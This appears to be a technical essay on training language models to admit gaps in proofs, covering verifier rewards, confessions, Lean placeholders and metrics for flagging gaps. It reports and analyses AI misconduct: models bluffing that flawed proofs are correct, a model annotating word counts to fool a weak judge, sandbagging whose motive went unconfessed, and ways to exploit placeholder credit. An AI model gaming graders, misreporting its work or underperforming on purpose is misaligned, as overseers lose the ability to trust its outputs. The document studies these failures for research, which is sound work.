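The verifier reads a problem and a proof, describes any flaws and gives a score. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a proof that is sound overall but has minor errors or omitted details scores 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap scores 0. Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs on this scale, and the verifier received a reward of 1 − |s′ − s| for giving score s′ to a proof they had scored s.

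This reward does not depend on the flaws that the verifier describes. A verifier could give a bad proof the right score and invent the reason, a fault that outcome rewards also allow in proofs. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second verifier, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. They multiplied the first verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the first verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. Some improvement was to be expected, because the meta-verifier supplied both the training signal and these ratings.

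Independent evidence suggests that invented reasons are common. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had eleven models judge 888 model-written proofs of university-level results. Average accuracy on flawed proofs fell by 12.3 points when a model had to give the right reasons as well as the right verdict. Kong and colleagues also trained a verifier, which caught 67.3% of flawed proofs in a held-out set when rewarded only for its verdicts and 72.1% when also rewarded for its reasons.

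### What each assessment earns

The generator, the model that writes the proofs, adds a self-assessment in the verifier's format, with its own score s′. If the verifier gives the proof s and the meta-verifier rates the self-assessment m, the reward is

R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m.

With m = 1, the main cases are:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
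| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The model receives a reward of 0.24 for a failed proof if it scores the proof honestly, and 0 if it presents the proof as correct. It gains much more by fixing the flaw, which would raise the reward to 1, so the reward mainly encourages the model to look for flaws and repair them before it finishes.

Suppose a GRPO group contains two sound proofs that the model recognises as sound, five failed proofs that it claims are correct and one failed proof that it scores honestly. The mean reward is 0.28 and the standard deviation is 0.42. The sound proofs get an advantage of +1.70, the false claims −0.66 and the honest assessment −0.09. An outcome reward would have given both kinds of failed proof −0.58. If all eight proofs failed and the model claimed that seven were correct, the honest response would get +2.65.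 As with abstentions, applying the advantage to the whole response would also reinforce any invented justification in the failed proof.

### When a false claim pays

These figures assume that the verifier always catches a flawed proof. A simplified calculation, which is not in the paper, shows what happens when it doesn't. Suppose the model knows that its proof is flawed, the verifier gives the proof 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise, and the meta-verifier is always satisfied. A model that claims the proof is correct expects

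q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q,

and a model that honestly scores itself 0 expects

q × 0.76 + (1 − q) × 0.24 = 0.24 + 0.52q.

Honesty earns a higher expected reward only when q is below one half. Changing the reward weights wouldn't move this threshold, because the model receives the proof's share of the reward whether or not it is honest. The choice therefore depends only on whether the verifier is more likely to pass the proof or to reject it.

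For a false claim, the assumption about the meta-verifier is close to what its instructions require, since it must accept any assessment that reports no defects, even if the proof contains obvious errors. An honest assessment has to describe a real flaw accurately, so m may be less than 1. Honesty then earns more reward only if (1 − q) × m is greater than q. With m = 0.8, the threshold for q falls from 50% to 44%.

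A model is often unsure whether its proof is flawed. If p is the chance that the proof is sound and a is the chance that the verifier accepts a sound proof, claiming correctness earns more reward on average when p × a + (1 − p) × q exceeds one half. The last column applies this rule with realistic values of a and q from Kong and colleagues' results, again with m = 1.

| Verifier | Accepts sound proofs | Accepts flawed proofs | Claiming correctness pays if the model is at least |
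|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 26.7% | 45% sure |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 29.4% | 42% sure |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.5% | 44.8% | 11% sure |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 51.0% | 0% sure |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 62.1% | 0% sure |

With a verifier as lenient as the last two, a model would maximise its reward by calling every proof correct. Even with the strictest verifier in the table, a model that is 50% sure does best by giving itself full marks. The self-assessment score is therefore closer to a prediction of the verdict than to a calibrated confidence like the percentages that RLCR trains.

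Kong and colleagues selected proofs that were hard for a verifier to judge, so these models would probably catch more of the flaws in ordinary proofs. But a generator trained against a verifier will tend to produce proofs whose flaws that verifier misses. The flaws that GPT-5.5 missed are also the kind that matters most here. Of the 112 flawed proofs it accepted, 66% had reasoning errors, which include unjustified leaps, and 22% had structural errors such as incomplete arguments.

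Repeated checking helps somewhat. Kong and colleagues' own verifier accepted 23% of flawed proofs in one pass and 15% when all eight passes had to accept the proof. If a flawed proof had an independent 23% chance of being accepted on each pass, almost none would pass all eight. Most of the remaining errors must therefore be ones the verifier consistently misses.

Shao and colleagues also used repeated checks to keep the verifier ahead of an improving generator. They collected several analyses of each new proof and had the meta-verifier check whether the reported flaws were real. A proof got the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses supported, or 1 if no analysis found a confirmed flaw. This procedure replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training.

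### A threshold test in small models

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested a similar threshold by experiment. In their coding task, a model calls a Python function CORRECT, which earns b without any check, or BUGGY with an input on which the function fails, which earns r if the input works. CORRECT resembles an assessment that reports no flaws, and BUGGY resembles one that has to name a real flaw. If the model finds a working input with probability p, honesty on buggy functions should survive when

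p × r / b > 1.

They compared this prediction with training runs in seven conditions, covering code, a logic task and school mathematics, with models of 1.5 to about 4 billion parameters. No run with a ratio above 1 ended with the model almost always bluffing. Most runs below 1 did, but a few just under the threshold recovered. On the logic task at a ratio of 0.95, honesty first fell to between 6% and 48% in all four runs, then climbed back to 68–85% because practice had raised p. In control runs that rewarded honest verdicts at random, at the same average rate as at the start, every model collapsed into bluffing.

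The same could happen with self-assessments. Suppose q = 0.4 and the meta-verifier accepts 60% of the model's flaw reports. An honest assessment agrees with the verifier and passes the check 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, while a false claim succeeds 40% of the time, so bluffing works better at first. If training raises the acceptance rate to 80%, an honest assessment succeeds 48% of the time and becomes the better choice. But the model has to improve before it stops reporting flaws, because it needs to keep writing these reports to get better at them.

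They also found that training on correct functions, for which CORRECT is the right answer, makes the model more likely to say CORRECT about buggy ones, so honesty can fall early in training even when the ratio is above 1. When BUGGY was rewarded too heavily, at a ratio of 3, the two code models called only 45% and 52% of correct functions correct, down from 80% and 74% before training. A large reward for admitting flaws in proofs could similarly lead a model to report flaws that aren't there, though the meta-verifier should limit this.

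Starting training at a high ratio and then lowering it worked better than starting low. On the harder version of the logic task, models that started at a higher ratio stayed at least 67% honest at a ratio of 0.92, while models trained at 0.92 from the start fell to 4–15% and ended at no more than 47%. In proof training, this would mean using easily checked flaws first and harder ones later.

### A marked gap scores no better than a hidden one

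The scoring rubric in DeepSeekMath-V2 doesn't distinguish an openly marked gap from a hidden one. It gives full marks only when the proof clearly demonstrates every step, so a proof containing "UNPROVED: 2p > n" scores at most 0.5, and 0 if the verifier considers the omission severe. A proof that instead says "Clearly 2p > n" should get the same score if the verifier detects the gap, and gets 1 if it doesn't.

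Even citing Bertrand's postulate might not be enough. Under the instructions, a proof that relies on a result from a paper must also prove that result to score 1. A verifier might make an exception for a textbook theorem, but a strict reading would require the model to prove the postulate or use something like the list of primes that suffices up to 1,000.

Suppose the verifier always notices a flagged gap and gives 0.5, while an unmarked gap gets 1 with probability q and 0.5 otherwise. The expected rewards, with m = 1, are:

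| How the model handles step 2 | q = 0.3 | q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Flags it in the proof and scores itself 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Leaves it unmarked, admits it in the assessment and scores itself 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Leaves it unmarked and scores itself 1 | 0.65 | 0.85 |

Flagging the step in the proof is never the model's best choice. With a good verifier, its best choice is to write the proof as if it were complete and then admit the gap in the self-assessment. The admission doesn't lower the proof's score, because the verifier scores the proof without access to the self-assessment.

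A reader who sees the whole response may lose little from this. The generator is instructed to go through the key and doubtful steps one at a time and explain each error and its effect, so a good self-assessment can identify step 2 as precisely as a flag would. But anyone who copies only the proof loses the warning. Giving a flagged gap 0.6 and an unmarked one 0.5 would be a simple change, though hiding gaps would still score higher on average if the verifier often missed unmarked ones.

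### What DeepSeekMath-V2 achieved

Using a large amount of computation, DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and four of six in the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on a fifth. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. For each problem, it generated 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times, then revised the best ones until one passed all 64 checks, or for at most 16 rounds. Mathematicians graded the proofs it submitted, so these scores don't depend on its own verifier.

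Shao and colleagues report that, on problems it did not fully solve, the generator "typically identifies the genuine issues in its proofs". This is some of the best evidence that a model can learn to admit a specific gap in a hard proof, because the gaps came from the model's own failure to complete the proof rather than from a deleted premise. The evidence is thin, though, since they give no percentage and there were only four such problems across the three competitions.

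A second experiment used 31 problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist. The model made 32 attempts at each problem and chose the best by its own scores. The chosen proofs were much better than average. The self-scores are clearly informative, but the verifier that measured proof quality was the same one whose scores the generator had learned to predict. There is no comparison with a generator trained on the proof score alone, so it isn't clear how much of the model's honesty came from the 0.24 weight on the self-assessment reward.

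Later work has adopted the verification more readily than the reward for self-assessment. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, trained a model by imitation on about 410,000 examples of writing proofs and 400,000 of verifying them. It scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 IMO. A former gold medallist graded every solution except the one to problem 2, which a language model graded because its long coordinate calculations were hard for a person to check. *QED-Nano* (2026) describes a much smaller prover that matches or exceeds DeepSeekMath-V2 when a program has it generate and combine many attempts. The researchers read some of its proofs to check whether it was exploiting its grader, and found a large discrepancy in scores on only one problem, again problem 2. Honest self-assessment is most useful when a proof is hard for people to check, but its honesty is then also hard to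 confirm.

### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) completely separates the admission from the answer. After answering, the model receives a further message requesting a report, called a confession. In it, the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions the answer should have followed, judges whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the report for honesty and completeness. This score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that admits to cheating keeps the reward it got by cheating.

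OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour such as cheating, inventing facts and breaking instructions. Averaged over the tests, the model broke an instruction and did not confess it in 4.4% of all responses. The share of violations it did not confess depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half of its responses, and 22% if it misbehaved in a fifth.

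In one experiment, the model trained against a judge that was bad at counting words. When a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, the model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence to get the judge to accept the counts as right. Its answers followed the word limits less well as training went on, even as the judge's scores for them rose. The same weak judge scored the confessions, yet the model eventually confessed to nearly all of these failures.

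A follow-up, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), explains this by comparing how likely lying and honesty are to succeed. If a lie about the answer would convince the confession judge half the time, honesty is the better strategy if the judge confirms honest confessions more than half the time. That should often be true, because checking one admitted fault is easier than searching an answer for every possible fault. A judge that would overlook "clearly 2p > n" in a long proof can easily confirm the admission that step 2 has no justification.

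This is an advantage over DeepSeekMath-V2's reward, which depends on agreement with the verifier's score. If the verifier misses a gap in a proof, a model that honestly reports the gap loses the 0.24 reward for agreement. A confession judge can use the admission to find the gap, then reward the admission. The judge also needs no labels showing whether the answer broke a rule, so OpenAI could add confessions to ordinary training tasks.

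A model may confess readily without training, so a low rate of hidden violations doesn't by itself show that the training worked. Barak and colleagues therefore compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to report breaking a specific instruction and less likely to report only that it was unsure. When the model had behaved well, it mostly reported this both before and after training.

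On a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, confessions seemed to get worse. The model usually admitted submitting wrong answers but left out that it did so to avoid a rule against deploying high-scoring models. The equivalent for a proof would be a model that admits step 2 is unsupported but doesn't say it tried to prove the step and failed.

### Errors the model has not noticed

OpenAI found that when the model failed to confess, it had almost always misunderstood ambiguous instructions or not realised that it had made a mistake. A model that invents a reason for step 2 because it can't find one would probably confess, but one that sincerely believes that primes are never far apart would not, because it doesn't know that this is false.

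A true step without a derivation may fall in between. The model may never have checked whether it could prove 2p > n, and having to list "every step is justified" as a requirement in its confession could prompt it to do so. This requirement would have to be explicit, because Barak and colleagues warn that a model may answer the confession's questions honestly but leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about.

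DeepSeekMath-V2 has a better chance of catching unnoticed errors, because its training also teaches it to find them. In each round, the generator starts as a copy of the verifier, which has learned from flaws that mathematicians marked. This training can therefore create a signal that the model lacked, whereas confessions reveal one it already has. But the generator will probably miss the same errors as the verifier it was copied from. If both treat the false claim about primes as true, the generator receives the full reward of 1 for a proof that relies on it.

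The two designs compare as follows.

| | DeepSeekMath-V2 | Confessions |
|---|---|---|
| Where the admission appears | In a self-assessment after the proof | In a separate report, on request |
| What earns the reward | Matching the verifier's score and naming real flaws | Convincing a judge that the report is accurate and complete |
| What the reward trains | Proof and assessment together | The report only |
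| Errors the model has not noticed | It may learn to find some | It mostly misses them |

Both reward an admission that comes after the answer and is separate from it, and both depend on a judge. Neither rewards a model for stopping at step 2 or marking that step in the proof.

### When nothing rewards the admission

Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, studied what happens to a model's admissions of failure when the reward doesn't depend on them. In the main task, the model had to combine four numbers into an expression that equals a target. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained by imitation to report failed attempts, and trained it twenty times with GRPO, rewarding only correct solutions.

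The twenty models solved between 34% and 49% of the problems, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. Very small changes could have a large effect on this share. When Feng and colleagues saved one model halfway through training and continued from that point ten times with different random samples, the final share ranged from 11% to 88%. In another test, they changed only how the hardware grouped the same calculations, and the share ranged from 19% to 85%.

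Admissions fell only slightly on average, from 68% to 63%, and half of the models ended above the starting rate, so outcome rewards don't always eliminate admissions. An attempt that has already failed earns 0 with or without an admission, but a model that stops early gives up its chance of success.

GRPO still discourages these reports, because the penalty on a failed response also applies to the admission. When Feng and colleagues shielded the report from this penalty in three pairs of runs, admissions rose by 19 percentage points on average. Confession training already includes this protection. Penalizing drift from the starting model on failed responses reliably made the runs more alike, which shielding did not, but the 1.5-billion-parameter models solved fewer problems as a result.

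A control experiment suggests why explicitly training models to admit failure might make their admissions more dependable. Models that learned to say "Thanks for the question" with no rule about when to say it ended up saying it in anywhere from 0% to 90% of their responses. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to say it, 19 of 20 models still followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. Feng and colleagues did not test a reward for admitting failure, so it is still a guess that rewarding honesty would stabilise it in the same way.

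### Moving the honest report out of the model

Confession training changes the same weights that produce the answers, so it could in principle change the answers too. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training an adapter to produce the honest report. The adapter is a small set of extra weights that is off while the model answers and on while it reports. Training it therefore can't affect the model's answers. This protects the model's abilities, but it also means the training can't teach the model to flag a step while writing the proof.

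## Declared gaps in formal proofs

Proof assistants, which check proofs written in a formal language, already let an author flag a step within the proof itself. In Lean, the proof assistant that all the systems below use, the author states a theorem and Lean displays it as a goal. The author then writes commands called tactics, each of which closes a goal or replaces it with simpler ones. When no goals remain, a small program called the kernel checks the complete proof against the rules of logic. Authors can build on Mathlib, a large library of theorems that Lean has already checked.

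In Lean, an author who can't yet prove a statement can write "sorry" in place of the proof. Lean then treats the statement as proved, but it issues a warning and records the gap. Anyone can have Lean list the axioms a theorem depends on, and the placeholder will appear in the list for that theorem and for every later theorem that uses it. In *Proof-Carrying Evolution*, Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues (2026) audit proofs about spacecraft controllers this way and reject any that depend on an axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones.

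### The factorial proof with one placeholder

In simplified Lean, the factorial argument looks like this:

```
theorem factorial_not_square (n : ℕ) (h1 : 2 ≤ n) (h2 : n ≤ 1000) :
    ¬ IsSquare n.factorial := by
  obtain ⟨p, hp, hpn, hmax⟩ := exists_largest_prime n h1     -- step 1
  have step2 : n < 2 * p := sorry                            -- step 2
  have step3 : p ∣ n.factorial ∧ ¬ p ^ 2 ∣ n.factorial :=
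    prime_divides_once hp hpn step2                          -- step 3
  exact not_square_of_divides_once hp step3                  -- step 4
```

The lemmas named in steps 1, 3 and 4 stand for short results that the author has already proved. Lean accepts the file with a warning, and its check of the other lines guarantees that n! is not a square if step 2 holds. This is the same conditional conclusion as in the flagged response to the factorial problem, but here the reader doesn't have to trust the model about steps 3 and 4.

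The placeholder doesn't show whether the missing statement is true. Lean would also accept the false claim that p > n − 10 if "sorry" stood in for its proof. The placeholder doesn't show that the step is hard either, since the author may not have tried to prove it. Here the gap is easy to fill, because Mathlib contains Bertrand's postulate and the rest of step 2 takes only a few lines.

### How training treats a placeholder

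Lean will also accept a file whose entire proof is the word "sorry", so rewarding a model whenever Lean accepts its file would teach it to write only "sorry". Developers therefore usually count a proof with any placeholder as a failure. *Paper2Lean* (2026), a system for formalising research papers, counts an item as proved only if it contains no errors, no added axioms and neither "sorry" nor its synonym "admit". ByteDance's *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) gives its proof-writing model a reward of 1 for a complete proof that Lean verifies and −1 for anything else. The factorial sketch would earn −1, the same as an attempt with no correct steps.

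Proofs that flag a gap and proofs that assert the missing step without deriving it are penalized equally. Lean rejects "clearly 2p > n" unless a proof comes with it, whereas an answer key checks only the final answer. The model therefore has no incentive either to hide the gap or to declare it.

ByteDance also removed every training problem that the starting model could not prove under any of its prompts. This makes sense for teaching a model to finish proofs, but it excludes the problems on which the best available response would be a sketch with a placeholder marking the gap.

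### Sketching first and filling later

Other systems use placeholders to mark work still to be done. *Seed-Prover 1.5* has a separate model that turns an ordinary-language proof into a Lean sketch, with its lemmas left as "sorry". The sketching model receives a reward of 1 if the sketch has at least three lemmas, Lean accepts its structure, and a language model rates its quality at 0.7 or higher. Otherwise the reward is −1. A sketch fails if the language model judges even one lemma false.

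This reward encourages a model to leave gaps, but the gaps mark where to divide the work, which need not be where the model is stuck. The factorial sketch would still earn −1 because it has only one placeholder. To earn the reward, the model would also have to leave some of the easy steps unproved.

*Seed-Prover 1.5* identifies hard lemmas by having its prover try to prove or disprove each one. If the prover disproves a lemma, the sketch model revises the proof sketch. If the prover can do neither, the system writes an ordinary-language proof of the lemma and sketches that proof, repeating the process down to a maximum depth. The system solved 88% of PutnamBench, a set of 660 undergraduate competition problems, compared with 54% for its prover alone, though the comparison doesn't hold computation fixed. It also solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition within nine hours.

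*Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system with a stricter rule for splitting a goal. Before its agents work on any smaller claims, they must prove in Lean that those claims together imply the original goal. Several agents then work on independent claims in parallel, and any agent can split its own claim further under the same rule. The system coordinates existing language models without new training.

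Turing Agent proved 82.66% of 248 research-level theorems from the RLMEval benchmark using DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Claude Code, a general coding agent, proved 86.69% with the same model. With GLM-5.3, Turing Agent was ahead by 2.42 points, so the benchmark doesn't show a clear advantage for either agent in finding proofs.

Turing Agent's work on unfinished proofs is more impressive. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by one of its models, some without complete Lean proofs. For a result about random hypergraphs, the Lean files included a framework for the theorem but left one lemma unfinished. Turing Agent completed the proof with 27 auxiliary results. Another proof, about random logic formulas, needed 108 auxiliary results.

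Turing Agent returns only complete proofs, so if a single lemma remains unproved, the user gets no proof. Returning the sketch with its remaining placeholders would be a simple change and would give the reader a proof with machine-checked flags on the missing steps.

### Scoring each tactic

Lean reports which tactics contain errors, so it can also supply a separate reward for each step. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) gives every tactic a score of 1 if the whole proof passes. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error score −0.05, while the first faulty tactic and all later tactics score −0.1.

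They subtract the group's average success rate from this score and add the result to the usual GRPO advantage, but only at the tactic's first token, which normally names the tactic. If two of eight proofs pass, the success rate is 0.25 and the advantages are:

| Tactic | Score | Advantage at first token |
|---|---|---|
| In a proof that passes | 1 | 1.73 + 0.75 = +2.48 |
| In a failed proof, before the first error | −0.05 | −0.58 − 0.30 = −0.88 |
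| In a failed proof, from the first error onwards | −0.1 | −0.58 − 0.35 = −0.93 |

A sound tactic in a failed proof is penalised almost as heavily as a faulty one. With 64 attempts per problem, the method raised a 7-billion-parameter prover's score on the competition benchmark MiniF2F from 56.7% to 59.2%, compared with about 57.9% for outcome rewards alone. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, the original prover and both trained versions scored about 19%.

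Kim and Yun treat everything after the first error as wrong because a language model bases each tactic on the text before it, and reasoning that continues from an invalid step can't be valid. Without this rule, scores on the two benchmarks were 0.7 to 1.2 points lower. This is modest support for the rule, since scores for individual settings varied by up to 0.9 points between runs.

The argument is convincing when the faulty tactic was supposed to transform the goal, because the later tactics then have no definite goal to work on. It is weaker for a step like "have n < 2p", which adds a separate statement. If the proof of that statement fails, Lean can report the error, take the statement as given and check steps 3 and 4 anyway. The rule marks both steps down even when they follow correctly from step 2.

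A declared gap should score slightly better than a failed attempt. Lean reports the placeholder "sorry" as a warning, so it would not count as the first error. If the proof still counted as failed, all four steps would score −0.05, whereas a failed attempt at step 2 would reduce steps 2 to 4 to −0.1. A developer who treated "sorry" as an error would remove this advantage and penalise two steps that Lean had checked.

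*MechMath* (2026) suggests a way to recover more of the sound work. Its "Sorrifier" replaces only the failing parts of a proof with placeholders and turns each placeholder into a new goal. Rewards could use the same procedure, giving steps 3 and 4 credit if they pass once step 2 has a placeholder. A verifier of ordinary-language proofs has to assume that step 2 is valid before judging the later steps, but Lean can do this mechanically.

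This kind of credit would be easy to exploit. A model could substitute a placeholder for the proof of a false statement, then derive the theorem from that statement in one line, because anything follows from a contradiction. It could also do this with a restatement of the theorem. The reward would need to include a check of the unproved statement, like those in *Seed-Prover 1.5*, which tries to disprove lemmas and checks whether they are easier than the original problem.

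### Proving one gap and proving the whole exercise

In *ProofGap*, Xie, Hui and colleagues (2026) measured how much easier it is for a model to fill one gap than to write the whole proof. They took 3,015 exercises with published solutions from Demidovich's analysis textbook and had a language model translate each solution into a structured form that preserves its steps. A program then went through the steps in order and turned each intermediate claim into a problem to prove from the facts available at that point. Later steps could use the claim as a fact, whether or not it had been proved. This produced 26,116 gaps, an average of 8.66 per exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol translated the gaps into Lean, and each has a Lean-verified proof.

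Three specialised provers with 7 or 8 billion parameters proved 32–35% of the gaps within eight attempts each, but only 3–4% of the whole exercises. Xie and colleagues also tested larger models on 280 gaps and the 280 exercises they came from, again with eight attempts:

| Model | Gaps proved | Exercises proved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.9% | 21.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.9% | 13.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 81.1% | 8.9% |
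| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 39.3% | 7.1% |

Some of this difference is expected. If a model had an independent 88% chance of proving each gap, it would prove all the gaps in an average exercise only about a third of the time. Whole exercises also require the model to find the intermediate claims, which the gap problems supply, and to fit the entire proof within the same 8,192-token limit.

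Scoring only whole proofs hides a lot of partial success. Among the exercises Goedel-Prover failed, it could prove at least one gap in 78% and at least half the gaps in 23%. A proof with half its steps checked and the rest marked "sorry" could be a useful start for a person or a stronger model.

ProofGap doesn't test whether a model can identify the gaps it has filled. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026), which presents a related benchmark, found that many models were overconfident when filling gaps in chains of equations. Models also often used inferences in their proofs that they rejected when shown them in isolation. A model's confidence is therefore a poor substitute for the checker in deciding where the placeholders belong.

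### Lean labels for ordinary sentences

Most users want proofs in ordinary language. In LeanPRM, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues use Lean to create training labels for a verifier that reads only prose. Claude models wrote proofs in which each sentence came with a matching line of Lean, and got no feedback that would have let them repair mistakes. Lean then checked the formal lines in order. When one failed, another language model judged whether the mathematics or only the formal syntax was at fault, and tried once to repair a syntax error. This produced 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labelled steps, without human annotation.

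A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these labels marked every step correctly in 74.7% of held-out proofs, compared with 48.2% before training and 60.3% when trained on human labels from an older data set. It also did better than the model trained on human labels on three of four outside benchmarks, but on the fourth, ProcessBench, it scored 74.9 to the other model's 83.0. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suspect it scored lower because their labels reject true steps that lack a justification, which ProcessBench often accepts. They haven't tested this explanation, but if it is right, LeanPRM would be more suitable for catching bridges.

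The most common fault in the data is an unjustified assumption, defined as a claim that the preceding steps don't support. "Clearly 2p > n" would fit this definition. But the label depends on the Lean line, so a step that says "clearly" in the prose could count as correct if the Lean derives the claim from Bertrand's postulate. It could also count as correct if the Lean line is just "sorry", a placeholder that Lean accepts. A search of the proofs labelled correct found only one with an explicit "sorry", so this is a minor problem in practice.

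LeanPRM labels the last step incorrect when a proof ends before reaching its conclusion. In one example, the argument is sound for 19 steps and then stops after defining a symbol, so the definition is labelled incorrect. A verifier trained on these labels would penalise a model for honestly stopping, even when its last step was sound.

Models' failed attempts to prove a theorem also seldom included a statement of the error. LeanPRM used a list of phrases to filter out incorrect proofs in which the failing step states its own error. With the final generation method, this filter removed only 2.3% of the incorrect proofs. That is only a rough indication of how rarely models flag a gap unprompted, because the prompt asked for a proof and the list will miss some admissions.

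### Translation and failed searches

Lean can check a step only if someone can express it formally. Most of the LeanPRM theorems came from collections that already had Lean statements, and Xie and colleagues dropped exercises that depended on figures. A medical diagnosis or a claim about where a physicist came from has no comparable formal version, and neither does much of the reasoning people want from language models.

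Even in mathematics, a formal statement may not mean the same as the original. Chen and colleagues had Turing Agent translate 143 theorems from theoretical computer science. With its two models, 97% and 99% of the translations passed Lean's checks, but a reviewing model judged only 57% and 62% faithful to the original. A complete proof of an unfaithful statement contains no placeholder, so nothing in the file reveals the problem. A checked theorem can also differ from the headline claim, as in one of the three OpenAI results they present. The manuscript concerns number systems of positive characteristic, such as arithmetic modulo a prime, but Turing Agent proved the corresponding theorem for characteristic zero, which includes the rational numbers. Chen and colleagues disclose this, but a reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof would not know about the difference.

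A bad translation can also make a sound step look underivable. If the translator of the factorial theorem left out the condition n ≥ 2, the statement would be false, because 1! = 1 is a square. Every attempt to prove it would fail, and a system that flagged steps after failed searches would treat the translation error as a gap in the mathematics. Xie and colleagues point out that a failed formal proof may reflect an error in the argument, a mistake in translation or a prover that was too weak. They cite another benchmark in analysis, MA-ProofBench, on which several models wrote many correct proofs in ordinary language but proved almost none of the same theorems in Lean.

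Every gap in ProofGap has a verified proof, so any failure to fill one is due to the prover. Goedel-Prover failed on 65% of the gaps after eight attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 21% of the smaller set with one attempt and 12% with eight, so about two-fifths of the steps it first failed to prove needed only more attempts. The rest could accurately be flagged as "not proved by this model in eight attempts", but not as "underivable" if that means no proof exists.

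## How flags are scored and how often current systems admit a gap

Scoring a model's flags requires first identifying the real gaps. Suppose experts review 1,000 proof steps and find that 100 are unsupported. A model flags 150 steps, and 60 of those are real gaps. It has flagged 60% of the gaps, and 40% of its flags are correct. A reader who checks only the 150 flagged steps will miss the other 40 gaps. The table compares this model with three policies that require no skill.

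| What the model flags | Gaps flagged | Flags that mark real gaps | Steps the reader checks | Gaps left unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | – | 0 | 100 |
| 150 steps at random | 15% | 10% | 150 | 85 |
| 150 steps, 60 of them gaps | 60% | 40% | 150 | 40 |
| Every step | 100% | 10% | 1,000 | 0 |

A model that flags or hedges on every step catches every gap, but the reader still has to check the whole proof. A benchmark that reported only the share of gaps flagged would give that model a perfect score. If the benchmark instead reported only the share of flags that are right, a model could score 100% by flagging only its most doubtful step in 1,000.

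Even when flags are useful, some unflagged steps still contain gaps. In the example, 40 of the 850 unflagged steps (4.7%) contain gaps, compared with 10% of all steps. If gaps occurred independently, a ten-step proof with no flags would have about a 62% chance of being free of gaps. Without a flagging model, any ten-step proof would have a 35% chance.

The share of flags that are right also falls as proofs improve. The model in the example wrongly flags 90 of the 900 sound steps, or 10%. At the same error rates, on proofs with only 10 gaps per 1,000 steps, it would flag 6 gaps and 99 sound steps, so only about 6% of its flags would be right. A stronger prover therefore needs a lower rate of false alarms, or most readers will soon stop checking its flags. Doubting sound steps also reduced the models' own accuracy in Theron's experiments.

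### Measures for whole answers and proofs

Real figures for single steps are scarce, but *Theoria* (2026) reports enough data to calculate the same measures for whole answers. Its system certifies a model's answer if it can turn the reasoning into a proof that passes its checks, and otherwise declines to certify it. The model answered 185 problems and got 30 wrong. The system declined to certify 80 answers, including 22 of the wrong ones.

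If declining counts as a flag, the system flagged 73% of the wrong answers, and 27.5% of its flags fell on wrong answers. A reader would check 80 answers instead of 185, and 8 wrong answers would remain among the 105 certified ones. Some of the flags on the 58 correct answers it declined may also have been justified, because the reasoning behind a correct answer can have a gap that comparing final answers doesn't reveal.

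For research proofs, the main cost is experts' time. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, calculate how many proofs an expert has to review for each valid one found. Let p be the share of proofs that are valid, c the share of invalid proofs that an automatic verifier rejects, and w the share of valid proofs that it wrongly rejects. The expert reviews everything the verifier passes, which comes to

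1 + (1 − p)(1 − c) / (p(1 − w))

proofs for each valid one. If a tenth of the proofs are valid and there is no verifier, this is 10.

Nie and colleagues try to raise c while keeping w low. Their method, OSVerify, splits a proof into smaller and smaller parts and has a model propose errors in each part. It then repeatedly asks a model whether each proposed error is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b was much better at judging specific proposed errors (AUROC 0.90) than whole proofs (0.68), although another model supplied the labels for the individual errors.

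In a test on 94 solutions to research-level problems, with at most 5% of valid solutions wrongly rejected, repeated votes on the whole proof rejected 35.9% of the invalid solutions. OSVerify rejected 58.0%, or 62.3% after further training. If a tenth of the proofs were valid and exactly 5% of those were wrongly rejected, an expert would review about 7.1 accepted proofs for each valid one with repeated votes, 5.0 with OSVerify, and 4.6 with OSVerify after further training.

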